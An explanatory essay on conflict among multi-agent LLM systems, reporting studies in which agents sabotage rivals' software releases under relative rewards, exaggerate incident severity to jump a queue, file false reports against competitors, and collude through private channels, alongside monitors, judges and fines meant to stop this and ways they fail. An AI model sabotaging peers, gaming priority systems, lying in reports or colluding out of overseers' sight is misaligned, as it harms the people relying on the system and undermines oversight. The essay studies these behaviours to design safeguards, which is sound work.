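Agents in a company often have access they do not need. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) instructed each of two copies of a model to prepare its own software release on a shared system, but the system let either copy cancel the other's jobs.

Kanchi told some agents to maximise their own score S, and others to maximise 50 + (S − rival's score)/2. Under the second rule, an agent heading for 0 against a rival's 100 would get a reward of 0, but could raise it to 50 by ruining the rival's release. Kanchi also varied whether the list of suggested actions included ruining the release and whether it stated the consequence. Each combination had 52 episodes per model, and the table shows the number in which an agent interfered.

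| Reward and suggested actions | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, interference listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score, interference and consequence listed | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative score, interference listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative score, interference and consequence listed | 18 | 52 | 48 |

This experiment compared reward rules, which the earlier experiments with language-model agents did not do, although the reward existed only in the prompt. Scoring agents on their own results nearly eliminated interference. No agent interfered when the list of actions omitted interference, even though the tool for it remained available. Omitting it takes almost no effort but is a weak safeguard, since Anthropic's agents locked each other out of their machines without any such list. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in a combined 100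 episodes. The most common reason in their explanations was that interference would be harmful or unfair. A less common reason was that the rival's work was outside their assignment.

Kanchi then tested two ways of blocking interference in a simulated security team, where each agent had one incident to resolve before a deadline. One was a program that refused any action on an incident assigned to another agent, and the other was a smaller language model that judged each action before it took effect. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents interfered in 27 of 40 episodes and made the other agent miss its deadline in 15. Both methods stopped all the interference, and missed deadlines fell to zero with the program and to one with the judge.

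The program needed only an accurate list of assignments and no extra calls to a language model, while the judge needed 10 to 30 calls per episode, each taking about 0.8 seconds. In a separate demonstration, the judge also blocked an action that would have helped the other agent, because it checked only whose incident the action named. The program would block such help too.

Agents could still harm each other by exaggerating the severity of their own incidents, since the most severe incident received attention first. Such exaggeration caused the one missed deadline under the judge, and neither method could detect it because the agent was changing only its own record. A queue ordered by self-reported urgency is a contest, and limits on access do not remove the reward for exaggerating, so someone other than the competing agents has to set the urgency.

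Separate workspaces prevent direct damage more reliably, but they also prevent repairs and shared discoveries. A milder form of separation is to hide some information from the agents. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), hiding both the other agents' earnings and error notices substantially improved the performance of smaller models such as o3-mini on tasks that required sharing information. According to the paper, however, this may also remove signals that more sophisticated agents use to coordinate.

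### Letting agents report each other

A platform with many independent agents cannot watch all of them closely, so it may ask them to report rule-breakers. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested this in simulations of social media marketing, chatbots competing for users, and fishing in a shared lake. Each simulation had rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims about products. Half of the agents were bad actors. In some versions, these agents used a model fine-tuned on unrelated harmful material, such as bad medical advice and insecure code. In others, prompts told them to win at all costs or to abuse the reporting system.

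At first, any report removed the accused agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation. In the marketing and chatbot settings, the fine-tuned bad actors filed many false reports against competitors, although their training did not involve reporting. The platform removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as offenders. The bad actors' reports were mostly accurate in the fishing setting, where an agent gains most by removing whoever takes too many fish.

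Ye and Steinhardt compared five ways of handling reports. The scores below come from tests with fine-tuned bad actors and measure how well each method removed offenders while sparing other agents. A score of 1 means the method did no better than removing agents at random.

| What the platform does with a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
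| Has a small language model check it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also removes the accuser if the check fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Weights it by the accuser's record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Does the same, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

In the fourth method, an agent with v confirmed and f rejected reports has a reputation of (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), which starts at two thirds. The platform checks an accusation only when the accusers' reputations add up to at least two thirds. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but one false report lowers its reputation to a half, and it then needs a second accuser. A bad actor can keep its reputation up by mixing true reports with false ones. The fifth method counters this by making each false report count for more than the last. If the first counts as three rejections and the second as six, a new agent's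 reputation falls to a third and then to a sixth.

Checking reports worked better than automatic removal in all 12 combinations of setting and bad actor, which supports using outside judges. Growing penalties were the most dependable method, ranking first or second in 11 of the 12. Compared with verifying every report, they required 24% less checking in the marketing setting and 37% less in the chatbot setting, but 6% more in the fishing setting. Removing false accusers worked best against agents with explicit instructions to abuse the system. But it did worse than chance with fine-tuned chatbots, partly because it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake.

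The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive the checker. A judge can also introduce errors. In the Hunger Game Debate, the fair judge halved the share of correct answers to search questions.

Punishment does not always deter agents. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had ten agents compete with posts and sometimes removed the harmful ones. Agents chose harmful content 63% of the time after a removal and 35% of the time after a round without one. Removal may not have caused this difference, since the agents that prefer harmful content also lose posts most often. But nine of the ten would have earned more without their harmful choices, so penalties that made those choices unprofitable did not stop them.

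### Two targets for one stockroom

Replacing ranks with fixed individual standards does not prevent conflict if one agent can meet its standard only at the other's expense. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* with an invented retail company that uses two agents. Neither is rewarded for beating the other, but agent A has to keep products available while agent B has to minimise the money tied up in unsold stock.

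A product occasionally sells out, so A raises its orders to keep three months of stock. B sees cash tied up in slow-moving goods and delays the orders. A then marks every order as "critical". B responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so A splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and excess stock, although each agent meets its own target.

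Neither agent's target leads to the right decision. Suppose, for example, that each month of stock costs $2,000 to store and finance. Lost sales cost the company $6,000 if it holds one month of stock, $1,500 if it holds two and $500 if it holds three.

| Stock held | Storage and finance | Lost sales | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $2,000 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Two months | $4,000 | $1,500 | $5,500 |
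| Three months | $6,000 | $500 | $6,500 |

B prefers one month and A prefers three, but two months is cheapest. The conflict adds further costs: if the supplier gives 10% off a $45,000 order, splitting it into five orders of $9,000 loses the $4,500 discount.

The company could instead score both agents on the total cost. They would then agree on two months, but the score, like any shared reward, would not show which of them had made a mistake.

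Another solution is to name an authority for each decision. *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes investment systems in which an analyst chooses which shares to buy and a risk manager can veto the size of the purchase. In the retail company, one agent could set the stock level and the other could arrange payment within that limit. This ends the argument, but an authority with the wrong target would impose that target on the others. An authority also needs rules that agents cannot evade. The finance chief's limit failed because it applied to single orders, whereas a limit on each week's total would have counted the split orders together. When Anthropic's agents received conflicting orders, some asked for a human to decide, but the experiment did not test whether naming someone in advance would have prevented the sabotage.

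Reid and colleagues suggest looking for such conflicts before deployment by simulating several months of purchases. The simulation records each agent's results against its target, the company's profit, and how many orders the agents split or mark as critical. If both agents meet their targets while profit falls, the problem is in the targets.

### Sabotage or collusion

These remedies reduce rivalry, and rivalry can be useful. Competitors have a reason to expose each other's misconduct, and customers benefit when sellers undercut each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) therefore distinguishes cases where agents should cooperate, as in a team, from cases where they should compete, as in a market. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, the agents cooperated with each other at their customers' expense.

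Evidence from firms suggests that competitors may sabotage one another when they don't collude. Spagnolo, Bloomfield and Marvao, in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, found that companies are more likely to tie their chief executive's pay to performance relative to other firms while they belong to an illegal cartel. The companies often drop such pay as soon as the authorities detect the cartel. The researchers propose that relative pay normally tempts executives to harm rival firms, even at a cost to their own, and that a cartel restrains them. An organiser who relies on rivalry to prevent collusion may therefore have to accept some sabotage.

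But rivalry does not reliably prevent collusion, because agents paid by rank can gain by agreeing to work less. In the earlier tournament at full strength, each of two agents spends $500 on effort. If both did nothing, each would still win half the time and save the $500. Under a piece rate, an agent that stopped working would lose more pay than it saved in effort, whatever the other agent did. Competing language-model agents also form alliances against other competitors. In one game in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), most of the harm came from colluders hindering their victims.

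Agents with a common goal may collude too, though the evidence is weaker. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave two members of a cooperative team a private channel without telling them to favour each other. With 11 of 19 models, the pair did better relative to their teammates than in teams without the channel, but chance would produce nine or ten. When the pair were told to maximise their own joint reward, they gained an advantage with 15 of the 19 models. In a simulated hospital, alliances that included the agent in charge of shared resources were the most successful, so that role needs the closest supervision. Auditing private messages and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

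An organiser can also punish collusion directly. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets in which two language-model firms sold several goods and could avoid competition by specialising in different ones. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without rules and in 44% when the prompt contained a written ban. It fell to 6% when a program monitored the market and imposed fines of up to a whole round's profit. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings. It punished the same market patterns that the researchers used to measure collusion, so part of the drop may come from firms avoiding those patterns without competing harder.

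In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose leniency, under which the first colluder to confess escapes punishment. This makes each member of an alliance afraid that another will confess first. But it also rewards accusations, so the platform would need protection against the false reports that Ye and Steinhardt observed. Penalties are also weaker against software, because an owner can replace a punished agent with a slightly altered copy that has a clean record. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties could discourage useful cooperation, which can look like collusion.

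Removing rivalry also removes some of the information that comparisons provide. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (2024) finds that relative evaluation is the best scheme when a common shock makes the agents' results perfectly correlated.

An organiser of software agents can keep much of this information by running a reference agent on a sealed copy of each task and using its result to adjust the working agents' fixed standards for luck that affects them all. The organiser would have to pay for the extra runs, and would learn nothing from them about how well an agent helps its teammates. If the organiser ran the working agents themselves on sealed copies and kept only the fastest, it would bring back a tournament, but the agents could not reach each other's work.
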